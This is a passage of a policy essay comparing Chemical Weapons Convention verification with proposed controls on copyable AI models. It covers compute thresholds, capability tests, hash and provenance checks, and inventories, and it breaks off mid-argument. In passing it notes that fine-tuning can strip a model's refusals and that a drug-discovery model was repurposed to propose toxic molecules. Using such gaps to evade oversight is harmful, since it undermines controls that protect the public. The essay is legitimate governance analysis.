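# Chemical-weapons-style verification for AI systems that can be copied

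## The Chemical Weapons Convention and what makes AI models different

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the international treaty that bans chemical weapons. Its members must declare any chemical weapons they hold, let international inspectors into military sites and parts of the chemical industry, and destroy the weapons while inspectors watch. Arms-control specialists use the word "verification" for gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping to an agreement. As AI systems have become more capable, researchers and former officials have proposed putting the most dangerous ones under a similar agreement. The main difficulty is that an AI model is a computer file, which anyone who holds it can copy.

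### What the Convention bans and who runs it

Governments began signing the Convention in January 1993, and it entered into force in April 1997. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of poison gas in war but left states free to make and store it. Members of the Convention may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and they must destroy any they have. Standfield (2021), in *Lessons from the Chemical Weapons Convention*, counts some 70 years of norm-building and negotiation before governments agreed on this wider ban. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, put the membership at 193 states. Israel has signed the Convention but not ratified it, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither.

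Under the Convention, any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a chemical weapon, even if it is not in a shell or bomb. Chemicals are exempt if their holder keeps them for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, research or industry, in types and amounts that fit the purpose. The drafters needed a rule like this, known as the general purpose criterion, because so much of the relevant chemistry is ordinary. Standfield gives pesticides and ballpoint pen ink as examples of products with a possible weapons use.

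The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the treaty. Its founders modelled it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear programmes into weapons programmes. All members meet in a Conference of the States Parties, which elects an Executive Council of 41 members. The Swiss diplomat Sabrina Dallafior, who became Director-General this year, runs the daily work and manages the staff, including the inspectors. Each member state also has a National Authority, which gathers the information the treaty requires and sends it to the OPCW.

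The OPCW depends on its members to pay for this work. According to Koblentz (2026) in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, Dallafior warned diplomats in October that the organisation was running out of funds and might have to cut core activities because members, above all the United States, had not paid their dues on time.

### The tasks, in order

Verification starts with definitions, because an inspector can only check conduct against a rule. Besides the general purpose criterion, the Convention has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, each with its own limits.

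Each member then makes a declaration, a formal statement of its holdings and activities that the treaty covers. A state with chemical weapons declares its stocks, the places that store them and the plants that made them. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents when it joined in September 2013, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

Inspectors compare the declaration with what they find on site. They also routinely visit commercial plants, whose owners worried during the negotiations about shutdowns and losing business secrets. The drafters added managed access in response, a set of rules that let inspectors check compliance while the host protects unrelated secrets.

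The OPCW observes the destruction of chemical weapons so that it can certify it. The United States finished destroying the last large declared stockpile in 2023, but smaller operations continue. Defence24 reports that in August 2026 the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs in Syria.

Syria's former government had hidden those bombs from the inspectors. For such cases, the Convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any site on another member's territory, declared or not. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the notice period as 12 hours.

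Finally, the OPCW has only modest powers of its own to respond to a violation. It can suspend a member's rights and privileges, as it did with Syria in 2021, and refer grave cases to the UN Security Council. Wasil recounts that Russia's support for Syria blocked stricter measures in the Security Council. Syria has since regained its rights under a new government. In its *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* in October 2026, Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office said that Russia had repeatedly used Novichok nerve agents and was the greatest threat to the Convention.

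### What an AI model is

The AI systems in this report are mostly large language models, which power chatbots and software agents. Each model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a much shorter program that combines them. The numbers are the valuable part, and the program is usually not very secret. "Model weights" means the file that contains the numbers.

Training produces the numbers that make up a model's weights. The developer starts with random values and feeds the model enormous quantities of text. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of words, the weights hold much of what the model needs to answer questions or write software. Nobody chose the individual values, and nobody can yet tell from them everything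 the model can do. Developers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it took, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

Using a nerve agent consumes it, but running a trained model to produce outputs, called inference, does not change its weights. One file can therefore serve any number of users for any length of time.

This report uses "derived model" to mean a model made from another by fine-tuning, compression or distillation. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. It costs a small fraction of the original training run and can add skills or stop a model from refusing dangerous requests. Compression makes the model's file smaller, for instance by storing each number less precisely or dropping numbers that matter little, and usually lowers its quality somewhat. In distillation, a developer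 trains a second model to imitate the first model's outputs. The developer needs only those outputs, not the first model's weights, and the second model can have a different size and internal design.

### Copying, in numbers

Take a model with one trillion parameters, each stored in 8 bits. The figures that follow are an illustration and describe no particular system.

One trillion parameters × 8 bits = 8 trillion bits, or 1 terabyte.

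8 trillion bits ÷ 10 billion bits per second = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

At 10 gigabits per second, a common speed within and between data centres, the whole model can be copied in about 13 minutes, leaving the original intact. If every machine with a copy sends one on at the same speed, ten rounds of copying produce 1,024 copies in a little over two hours.

Training a model takes far more resources than copying one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with a trillion parameters, all in use at every step, would therefore need 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train on 15 trillion tokens. Twenty thousand advanced chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, would take about 130 days. The chips fill a large building and draw power on the scale of a town, but the trained model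 fits on a pocket-sized disk.

The thirteen-minute figure covers only the transfer itself, over a link carrying no other traffic. A developer can restrict what leaves the machines that store its weights, and sending a terabyte through a low-bandwidth, closely monitored connection is slow and easy to notice. These restrictions make a first theft harder, but they do nothing about copies that already exist elsewhere or about open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for anyone to download.

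If a tonne of nerve agent leaves a depot, an inspector under the Convention can discover the loss by weighing what remains and checking the old records. This method cannot detect the copying of an AI model, because the original stays in place. Copying also makes destruction harder to verify. An inspector who watches a chemical stockpile burn knows that this quantity no longer exists, but one who watches an operator wipe a disk knows only that this disk no longer holds the file, since other copies may remain.

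### The file, the capability and the activity

An agreement on AI could govern three different things, and proposals are not always clear about which of them they mean.

An agreement could control the file itself by naming particular models, limiting who may hold their weights and requiring everyone else to delete them. Such a rule would be precise, because a short digital fingerprint computed from a file's contents is enough to tell whether two files are identical. But even light fine-tuning changes the fingerprint while leaving nearly everything the model can do intact.

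An agreement could instead restrict any model that has a specified dangerous capability, regardless of which file it comes in. This is closer to the general purpose criterion, which covers chemicals that are not on any list. It would cover derived models, including a distilled model that shares no weights with its source. However, someone would have to determine what a model can do, which is harder than identifying a chemical from a laboratory sample. When a tester fails to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, the model may still be capable of it, because a more skilled tester or a little fine-tuning might have succeeded.

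The remaining option is to govern the training or running of models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training with FLOP thresholds and verify the caps largely by tracking AI chips. The agreement would also restrict some research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. The comparison with chemistry works best here, because chips, buildings and power lines are physical things that inspectors can count. The weakness is that a cap on training does not affect models that already exist, and running a copy takes far less equipment than training the model did. In the example above, a single server with eight chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can just hold the weights.

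The Convention covers substances, judges them by their effects on living things and their holder's purposes, and bans activities ranging from development to use. An AI agreement would probably have to combine these three approaches too. Much depends on which one it relies on most, since a regime that is good at detecting large training runs may be nearly unable to detect stored model files.

### Knowledge was never under control either

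Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention is relevant to an AI agreement, even though the Convention deals with matter and an AI agreement would deal with information, because chemical weapons also depend on knowledge that no treaty can erase. German chemists first made sarin in 1938, and when states later destroyed their stockpiles, the knowledge stayed in archives, in patents and in the heads of thousands of chemists. That knowledge may now be getting easier to obtain. According to a March 2026 OPCW report on AI and the Convention, described in Tech Policy Press' *The world has arms control regimes*, AI tools are already transforming chemical research. Molecular modelling and synthesis planning help researchers identify chemical pathways faster and with less expertise than before.

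The Convention has worked, to the extent it has, by controlling the precursors, plants, munitions and stocks that people need to turn knowledge into a usable weapon. These take up space and take time to rebuild. For AI, it is therefore useful to ask what people need besides the information in order to use it, and how much of that an inspector could see.

A leaked AI model is a good deal worse than a leaked recipe for a nerve agent, because much less is needed to put it to use. Someone with the recipe still needs ingredients, equipment, skill and a willingness to risk death, while someone with the model's weights needs electricity, fairly ordinary software and suitable chips, which also have many harmless uses.

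In one respect, though, weights are easier to guard than a recipe, because nobody can memorise a trillion numbers or work them out from a textbook. A person without the file has to steal it, receive it from someone, or pay for a training run (or for distillation, which still takes chips and access to the original model's answers). As long as only a handful of companies hold copies of a model, there is a specific file to protect and there are few places to inspect. This advantage ends when the weights get out, and any later agreement seems unlikely to restore it in full.

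### Who is making the comparison

People with experience of the Convention take the parallel with AI seriously. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, published in TIME on 17 September 2026, argues that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. It was written by Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who was Director-General of the OPCW at the height of the Syrian crisis. After the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Robinson had called for "binding, globally agreed regulations" in a statement for The Elders, a group of former leaders. In 2025 both signed an open letter asking governments to agree on red lines for AI; CoinGeek quotes Üzümcü's warning there of "serious and potentially irreversible damages to humanity". The precedents are a fair answer to those who think that rival states can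 never agree on such things, but they don't show whether the OPCW's methods would work on a file.

Some governments have moved in the same direction. IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* mentions a proposal by Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries for common safety protocols, mandatory risk assessments before release, independent evaluations and an international agency to oversee frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, sets out an AI treaty article by article, with the relevant precedents beside each one. Its drafters concede that many of their numerical thresholds are guesses.

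Others are more guarded. Wasil thinks a verification body would be valuable, but points out that states created the IAEA after the use of atomic bombs in the Second World War had made the danger plain, whereas experts still disagree about whether and when AI might cause a comparable catastrophe. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* compares a verification regime with a non-proliferation regime and an international monopoly on advanced AI. A monopoly would need less invasive monitoring but might limit national sovereignty somewhat. The paper concludes that it is too soon to tell which of the three is most feasible.

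The pace of change is another concern. AMC Insights (2026) argues that the Convention's 1997 protocols still largely hold because chemical weapons have not fundamentally changed, whereas AI capabilities are superseded every 6 to 24 months and inspection rules would need continuous revision. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, since Britain's October statement to the OPCW Council also asked members to update their verification system in light of new technology.

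AMC Insights proposes a new organisation that would copy the OPCW's institutions, especially its way of involving industry, and base its technical design on the body that monitors nuclear tests through a worldwide network of sensors. It would start with constant monitoring of power grids, chip exports, traffic to cloud services and data volunteered by companies. Inspectors would follow up anomalies in person, and some anomalies would trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state had to accuse another. Nearly all of this monitoring looks for signs that someone is training or running a model, and a copy stored unused on a disk draws no unusual power and sends no traffic.

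## Deciding what the rules cover

An inspector who finds a file of model weights has to know whether the agreement covers it. The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its coverage in two layers. The general purpose criterion defines what counts as a chemical weapon, and three schedules of chemicals determine what states must routinely report and open to inspection.

### A broad ban and three lists

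Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals and their precursors, munitions designed specifically to harm people with those chemicals, and equipment designed specifically for use with such munitions. The exemption for chemicals with permitted purposes holds only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

The condition about types and quantities gives inspectors something to check. A laboratory that says it is studying antidotes can justify a few grams of a nerve agent but not a warehouse full of it. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* defines a toxic chemical as a weapon by default, so the holder must justify having it. The drafters therefore did not have to foresee what later chemists would invent. Chlorine is on none of the lists, and waterworks use it, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone drops it on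 a town, as happened in Syria.

Purpose is hard to judge on a routine visit, so the Convention also has schedules. Schedule 1 contains highly toxic chemicals with a history as weapons, such as sarin and mustard gas, and key ingredients for the last step of making them. These have few peaceful uses, and states may keep them only in small amounts and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection against attack. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used in certain inks and is also a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a First World War poison gas now used to make plastics. Reporting and inspection duties are heaviest for Schedule 1 and lightest for Schedule 3.

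A chemical that is on no schedule is still illegal as a weapon. Leaving it off the schedules mostly means that its holder has no routine duty to report it.

### The Novichok case

Claims about the Novichoks, a group of Soviet nerve agents, circulated for years before states added them to the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Kelle (2022), in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, recounts that the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board examined the claims in 2011 and found nothing it could verify. Published accounts disagreed about the chemical structures and offered almost no experimental data, and the schedules stayed as they had been in 1997.

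On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia in the English city of Salisbury. Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated, either by design or because it had lost control of its own material. It also accused Russia of failing for years to declare a weapons programme dating from the 1970s. Russia rejected the accusations. At Britain's request an OPCW team collected its own samples, and independent laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. A second poisoning followed in nearby Amesbury on 30 June. According to ITV's *Novichok added to banned list of chemical weapons after Salisbury poisoning* (2019), Dawn Sturgess died and her partner, Charlie Rowley, survived with lasting health problems. The Skripals and a police officer, Nick Bailey, also survived.

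Britain's case did not depend on whether the schedules listed the agent. Assassination is not a permitted purpose, so the agent was a chemical weapon as soon as someone made it for that use. A state that held a stock for such a purpose had to declare and destroy it.

Governments still wanted the agents listed. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two families of chemicals to Schedule 1, and Russia submitted its own package six weeks later. The Executive Council approved the joint proposal in January 2019. It rejected Russia's in February, largely because the OPCW's staff had found that one of its five elements did not meet the Schedule 1 criteria. Russia and Burundi then objected, which sent both proposals to the full Conference. Russia dropped the disputed element, and the Conference adopted the rest by consensus on 27 November 2019. The changes took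 effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

The joint proposal described two families of molecules. Members of a family share a core and differ in four variable parts. Kelle reports an estimate of about 300 billion possible structures, not counting some permitted variations. Critics objected that many of these might not be very toxic and that two families might be too few. Russia's proposal instead covered a small number of closely specified molecules.

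Listing the new chemicals in Schedule 1 made them subject to particularly strict declaration and verification rules, according to Costanzi Research's *CWC Schedule 1 Amendment*. Under OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), states had to report any transfer of these chemicals from 7 June 2020. A state that planned to continue existing work with them at an undeclared facility had until 2 October to declare that facility, and inspectors would then visit as soon as possible.

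In August 2020, less than three months after the amendment took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another Novichok agent. It was not on any schedule either, though its structure combined features of chemicals that states had just added. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete and urges the Convention's members to reaffirm the general purpose criterion.

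The criterion made these weapons illegal from the start, but the agent used in Salisbury was discovered because people fell ill, not through an inspection. An AI agreement that relied only on a list would have similar gaps, while inspectors would have little to look for under one that relied only on purpose. Drafters could define a controlled model by its training compute, tested capabilities or name, or by its holder's purpose.

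### Training compute

Of the six operations that the usual rule of thumb counts for each parameter and token, roughly two go into predicting the next token. The other four go into working out how to adjust the weights. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 1.67 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × 100 billion × 1.67 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations.

An agreement could cover every model trained with at least a set amount of computation. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

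A compute rule catches large new training runs before anyone knows what the resulting model can do. Inspectors can check the compute used by applying the formula to the developer's records, or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. A thousand chips, each sustaining 400 trillion operations per second, reach 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. If the two results disagree, inspectors can ask why. The finished model file is much less informative because it shows the number of parameters but not the number of training tokens.

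The rule misses models that took little compute to make dangerous. Fine-tuning adds little to the total, and a distilled model may need a small fraction of the compute used to train the model it imitates. A specialised model for chemistry or biology may never come near the threshold. Copying takes no training at all, so the rule would need an explicit provision that copies and derived models have the same status as the original.

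A fixed threshold also becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, through better training data, designs and methods. Current estimates for language models include threefold and sixfold reductions a year, with wide uncertainty. The table starts from a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations when the parties adopt the rule. It also gives the time a single server with eight of the same chips would need, counting only arithmetic and ignoring memory limits.

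| Years after adoption | Compute needed, falling threefold a year | Time on one server | Compute needed, falling sixfold a year | Time on one server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 years | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 9.9 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.3 years | 1.7 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 13 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 100 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 134 days | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 17 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 15 days | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 11 hours |

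The table probably overstates what a small group could do. Some of the savings may appear only in large training runs, and companies may keep their best methods secret for a while. Even so, after three years at either rate, the original threshold would let through models far more capable than those it was meant to stop, and training a model as capable as those would no longer take a large data centre.

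The parties could lower the threshold every year, but each reduction would cover more universities and ordinary companies. They would also have to act much faster than the OPCW's members did over Novichok. The joint proposal took 600 days from submission to entry into force. In that time the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixfold at the slower rate and nineteenfold at the faster one. The parties could avoid some of this delay by writing a schedule of reductions into the original treaty or by letting a technical body set the threshold.

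### Tested capability

A capability rule would cover any model that can do a specified dangerous thing, such as giving someone with no chemistry training substantial help towards making a nerve agent. This is close to what governments worry about, and it can catch small specialised models that a compute threshold would miss.

In the OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a working group of 15 scientists and industry experts describes a proposal of this type for AI models used in biology. Its proponents recommend "red-flag" tests to find models that could significantly help someone carry out high-consequence misuse. The working group suggests that sellers of chemical design software might run similar tests before release, check who their users are, and block attempts to design prohibited chemicals.

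A positive result is good evidence that a model should be controlled, but a negative result can become outdated if someone fine-tunes the model or connects it to new tools. A chemical's toxicity doesn't change after a laboratory measures it, though the measurements may be missing. According to the OPCW group, there is so little public information about the four entries added to Schedule 1 in 2020 that the organisation has difficulty choosing suitable protective and detection equipment.

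Only people with specialist knowledge and access to the model can check a capability rule. They might work for the developer, a government institute or an international inspectorate, but they can't test a model they don't know about. They would also have to keep some tests secret, because a developer could prepare a model for known questions and good questions about weapons may contain hazardous information. The parties would need to agree in advance on what counts as "substantial help", since a government whose leading company is about to fail a test has a strong reason to dispute the pass mark.

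### Intended purpose

Applied directly to AI, the general purpose criterion would treat every model as controlled unless its holder keeps it for permitted purposes. It would cover a small model that a terrorist group had fine-tuned to help with poisons, while leaving a hospital free to use the same base model. Because the criterion doesn't specify a model's size or design, it would not become outdated as a compute threshold does.

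A rule based on purpose would be harder to apply to models than to chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats types and quantities as evidence of purpose, and model weights offer much less of that evidence. Testing antidotes doesn't require a tonne of sarin, but a student and an attacker could use identical copies of the same model. An investigator would have to look at what the holder did with the model, such as whether they removed its safeguards, what data they used to fine-tune it, and how much inference they ran.

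The OPCW group recommends drawing up a list of indicators of misuse, such as unusual patterns of queries on platforms that plan chemical syntheses and the use of anonymised connections for sensitive requests. The operator of an online service can look for these signs in its logs, but when a model runs on the user's own machine, no outside operator sees the queries. The group notes that people can already install some chemical design tools on their own machines.

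Service operators, police and courts would therefore do most of the checking under a purpose rule, often after harm had occurred. The rule also fits some AI risks poorly. Many supporters of an agreement fear that an advanced system could cause a catastrophe that nobody intended. A developer with entirely peaceful aims would comply with the rule and could still cause such a catastrophe.

### Names and derived models

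The parties could also list controlled models by name, much as some entries in Schedule 1 name a single chemical. They would identify each file by its hash, a kind of digital fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces a 256-bit hash, and the chance that an unrelated file will match it by accident is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so a developer could give it to inspectors without revealing the model.

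Like fine-tuning, changing one bit in a terabyte or saving the same numbers in another file format defeats this test, because the new file's hash has no useful resemblance to the old one. A list of hashes therefore identifies exact copies very reliably but cannot identify derived models.

Researchers have begun to develop tests for derived models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a method based on the fact that a derived model usually answers somewhat like its parent. The method compares the outputs of a suspect model with those of its supposed parent, using statistical tests to decide whether the two are more alike than unrelated models normally are. The tester can query both models through an online service without seeing their weights.

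They tried the method on more than 600 models with between 30 million and 4 billion parameters. It found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were derived. These are good results for a test that uses only outputs, but the largest model was 250 times smaller than the trillion-parameter example in the previous section. A screening programme would also face a different mix of models. Suppose inspectors test 10,000 models, of which 100 derive from a controlled one, and the test finds 85% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. They would correctly flag 85 models and wrongly flag 99, so a positive result would justify further questions but not an accusation.

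A model can also have several ancestors, because a developer may fine-tune a model that someone else had already fine-tuned, or merge the weights of several models into one. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises earlier methods for naming only the single most likely source. Its own method returns every candidate that resembles the suspect model significantly more than expected. This set should contain all the true relatives with at least a chosen level of confidence, but it may also contain models that are not relatives. Inspectors would still need to have the right ancestor among their candidates, so if an agreement required everyone to delete a model, some trusted body might have to keep a copy, or a large collection of its answers, to recognise its descendants.

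The parties would still have to decide how much resemblance is enough for the rules to apply. States could list the Novichok families because chemists can tell from a molecule's structure whether it belongs to one. Kelle notes that even this check is impractical for many of the officials who apply the rules. Software could help them, but the member states would first have to accept it. AI models have no agreed equivalent of a structural formula, so the parties would have to rely on a statistical score of resemblance.

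A rule based on descent can also be too broad. It would still cover a derived model that has lost the dangerous ability, just as the Novichok families may include chemicals of low toxicity. Distillation makes the boundary harder to draw, because text written by leading models is now common on the web and ends up in other models' training data. A sensible rule would probably count distillation as descent only when the imitation was deliberate and large-scale, and inspectors would need training records, not just outputs, to establish that.

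### Software that designs toxic chemicals

Some AI models bear directly on the Convention's subject. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that a commercial drug-discovery model they had reconfigured proposed about 40,000 molecules that it predicted to be highly toxic. In its report, the OPCW group notes that some of these molecules were related to known chemical warfare agents. In the group's view, such models can reduce the expertise needed to explore dangerous chemistry. However, the molecules were computer predictions, and anyone who wanted to use one as a weapon would still have to make it and find out whether the prediction was right.

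Such software does not seem to be a chemical weapon under Article II of the Convention. It is neither a toxic chemical nor a munition, and equipment counts only if it was designed specifically for use directly in connection with chemical munitions. A list of molecules is not a chemical either. But the Convention also restricts conduct. Article I forbids states to develop chemical weapons or to help anyone in any way to do what the treaty prohibits. A state that used the software to design a nerve agent for its army would arguably be in breach before it made any of the agent. The software would remain legal, and so would using it to find medicines.

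The OPCW group accepts that the OPCW has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI. It wants the organisation to keep a list of companies that sell chemical design tools, with special attention to tools that anyone can use without an identity check, and to contribute to certification standards. The group also recommends using AI to help the OPCW find gaps in the schedules before someone exploits them. The AI would map the thousands of possible relatives of known agents, which may be similarly lethal and fall outside current controls, and look for ways of making known agents from unlisted ingredients.

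The drug-discovery model is hard to cover with most definitions of a controlled model. Specialised models like this usually need far less compute than large language models, so a threshold of 10²⁴ would probably have missed it. A rule based on purpose would rightly have left a medicines company alone, but would not have alerted anyone to the danger. A list could have included the model only after someone recognised what it could do. A capability test would have had the best chance of catching it, if someone had thought to test drug-discovery software for this danger.

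### Whether a general-purpose technology can go on a list

Sceptics can object that schedules suit chemicals because the most dangerous ones have few other uses. A leading language model may write software, translate contracts and answer medical questions with the same weights that could help an attacker. Listing such models would put a large part of the economy's software under international supervision, but leaving them out would exclude the systems that prompted the agreement.

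The Convention partly addresses the problem of dual use. Phosgene has killed many people in war but is also an industrial commodity, so the treaty puts it on Schedule 3. Manufacturers may make and sell it, but they must report production above set tonnages and may receive inspectors. A schedule of AI models could work similarly, with reporting duties for most listed models and tighter limits for a few. Ordinary users who access a model through an online service never hold its weights, so the agreement could place the duties on the small number of companies that do.

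This reply is fairly convincing for models whose weights stay with their developers. It is much weaker for open-weight models, where thousands of people may have copies and no reason to register. The Convention can exempt small users because a small amount of phosgene can do only limited damage, whereas someone with one copy of a model has the whole model and can make more copies.

A workable agreement would probably keep the Convention's two layers. Compute thresholds and named models would determine who has to report, and capability tests would determine how strict the controls on each model are. A general clause based on purpose would cover dangerous models that nobody had listed. This clause could make a hidden model illegal from the beginning, as the Convention's did with Novichok, but it would not help an inspector find the model.

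## Declaring holdings and keeping an inventory

Once the parties agree on what the rules cover, each must declare what it holds. A state that joins the Chemical Weapons Convention has 30 days to do so, and inspectors then compare its declaration with the tanks, shells and ledgers they find on site. This comparison is much less useful for AI models, because someone can copy a model's weights without changing anything an inspector counts.

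### What members declare

In its first declaration under Article III of the Convention, a new member says whether it owns or holds any chemical weapons and whether another state keeps any on its territory. It gives the location and quantity of each stock and lists every plant it has had for making chemical weapons since 1 January 1946. It also reports any weapons it has sent to or received from other states since then, and submits a plan for destroying what it has. The history since 1946 helps inspectors judge whether the declared stock is plausible. If a plant ran for ten years, its output should roughly equal the total that the state now holds, has used and has already destroyed.

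States make declarations about industry every year. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives the treaty's rules for each class of chemicals. For Schedule 2, a state reports national totals for production, processing, consumption, imports and exports, with trade broken down by country. For each plant site above a threshold, it also reports the owner, address, building, production capacity, amounts handled and purposes. Reports on the past year are due within 90 days of its end. Plans for the coming year are due 60 days before it starts, and the state must report any work a company adds later at least five days before that work begins.

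The Convention also covers plants that make no scheduled chemicals, because their equipment could be used to make them. These plants produce "unscheduled discrete organic chemicals", a very broad class of carbon compounds. The rules are stricter for compounds that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are found in many chemical warfare agents.

The table gives the annual amounts above which a state must declare a site and above which the OPCW can inspect it routinely.

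| Chemicals | Declaration | Routine inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 g (any amount if the purpose is protection against chemical weapons) | Every declared site |
| Schedule 2, part A: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A: other chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 30 tonnes of one chemical | 200 tonnes of one chemical |
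| Other organic chemicals in general | 200 tonnes in total | 200 tonnes in total |

The Schedule 2 amounts apply to producing, processing or consuming a chemical in any of the past three years, or to plans to do so in the next year. The amounts in the other rows apply only to production. A state may also never hold more than 1 tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

The threshold for ordinary organic chemicals is two million times the Schedule 1 threshold, and the reports become less precise as the thresholds rise. A Schedule 2 site must state its quantities. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, a site that makes ordinary organic chemicals only has to report whether its yearly output is under 1,000 tonnes, between 1,000 and 10,000, or more. The OPCW can learn from this where the plants are and roughly how big they are, but the ranges are too wide to show whether a tonne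 is missing.

Honest declarations do not always agree with each other. The WTO (the World Trade Organization) notes that the amounts reported by exporting and importing states sometimes fail to match, partly because members had no common understanding of "import" and "export". In 2008 the Convention's members agreed on a meaning based on physical movement, for use in declarations only. It can also be hard to decide which products count, and the latest revision of OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) added a flowchart for working out whether a substance is a discrete organic chemical. Inspectors therefore have to distinguish ordinary confusion from concealment, even with substances that can be weighed.

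### Balancing the books

Inspectors check a quantity with a material balance. At a plant that makes thiodiglycol, for example, an ink ingredient and mustard gas precursor on Schedule 2, they would add the year's additions to the opening stock, subtract the removals, and compare the result with the amount on site.

Opening stock: 12 tonnes.

Produced during the year: 80 tonnes.

Turned into ink on site: 55 tonnes. Sold: 27 tonnes. Lost in waste: 1 tonne.

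Expected closing stock: 12 + 80 − 55 − 27 − 1 = 9 tonnes.

If the inspectors find 7.5 tonnes in the tanks, 1.5 tonnes are missing. Whether that matters depends on how accurately the plant measures. Suppose the errors in its flow meters, scales and tank gauges typically total about half a tonne. A gap of 0.4 tonnes would be within the usual error, but 1.5 tonnes is three times that error, so the manager would need to explain it. The cause may be innocent, such as a spill or a batch that someone recorded twice.

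The OPCW could not do this sum from the annual declaration alone. The treaty requires a Schedule 2 plant site to report what it produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported, but not how much it held at the beginning and end of the year. Inspectors have to get those figures from the plant's records, which the treaty lets them see to check that nobody has diverted the chemical.

Nuclear inspectors do the same calculation much more rigorously. Under non-proliferation treaties, states declare the amount and location of all nuclear material on their territory. International inspectors then regularly verify these accounts by taking measurements on site, using surveillance and checking each facility's layout, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023). Writers on AI often look to nuclear inspectors for a model, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI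 Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear precedents.

Nuclear accountants call the gap in the balance "material unaccounted for":

Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − measured closing stock.

The result is almost never exactly zero, and it can be negative, because every term is measured. The IAEA therefore compares the gap with the error it expects. It also sets a threshold for how much material matters, called a significant quantity. For plutonium this is 8 kg, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a first bomb. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a 2026 piece by Panda and fellow nuclear specialist James McKeon, describes the agency's core task as the timely detection of diverted significant quantities.

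Keeping an inventory works very well at a power station, because inspectors can count fuel rods one by one. It is harder at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel and extracts the plutonium. If a large plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and the standard error of the material balance is 1%, the IAEA's customary figure for such plants, that error amounts to 80 kg a year.

8,000 kg × 1% = 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

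If the inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing a loss, and can tolerate a false alarm in 5% of the years when nothing is wrong, the missing amount has to be about 3.3 times the standard error:

3.3 × 80 kg = 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Taking stock every month lowers the smallest detectable loss to about 22 kg a month, ignoring the plutonium in the pipes, but that is still more than the yardstick. In 2003 Japan disclosed a shortfall of 206 kg that had built up over 25 years at its Tokai reprocessing plant, and it later attributed most of this to waste and radioactive decay. At such plants the IAEA supplements material accounting with seals, cameras and resident inspectors. Even the best material accounts leave a margin of error, which inspectors can calculate.

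### The argument from copying

The case against treating model weights in the same way is short.

1. An inventory exposes diversion because matter that someone removes is missing from the stock.
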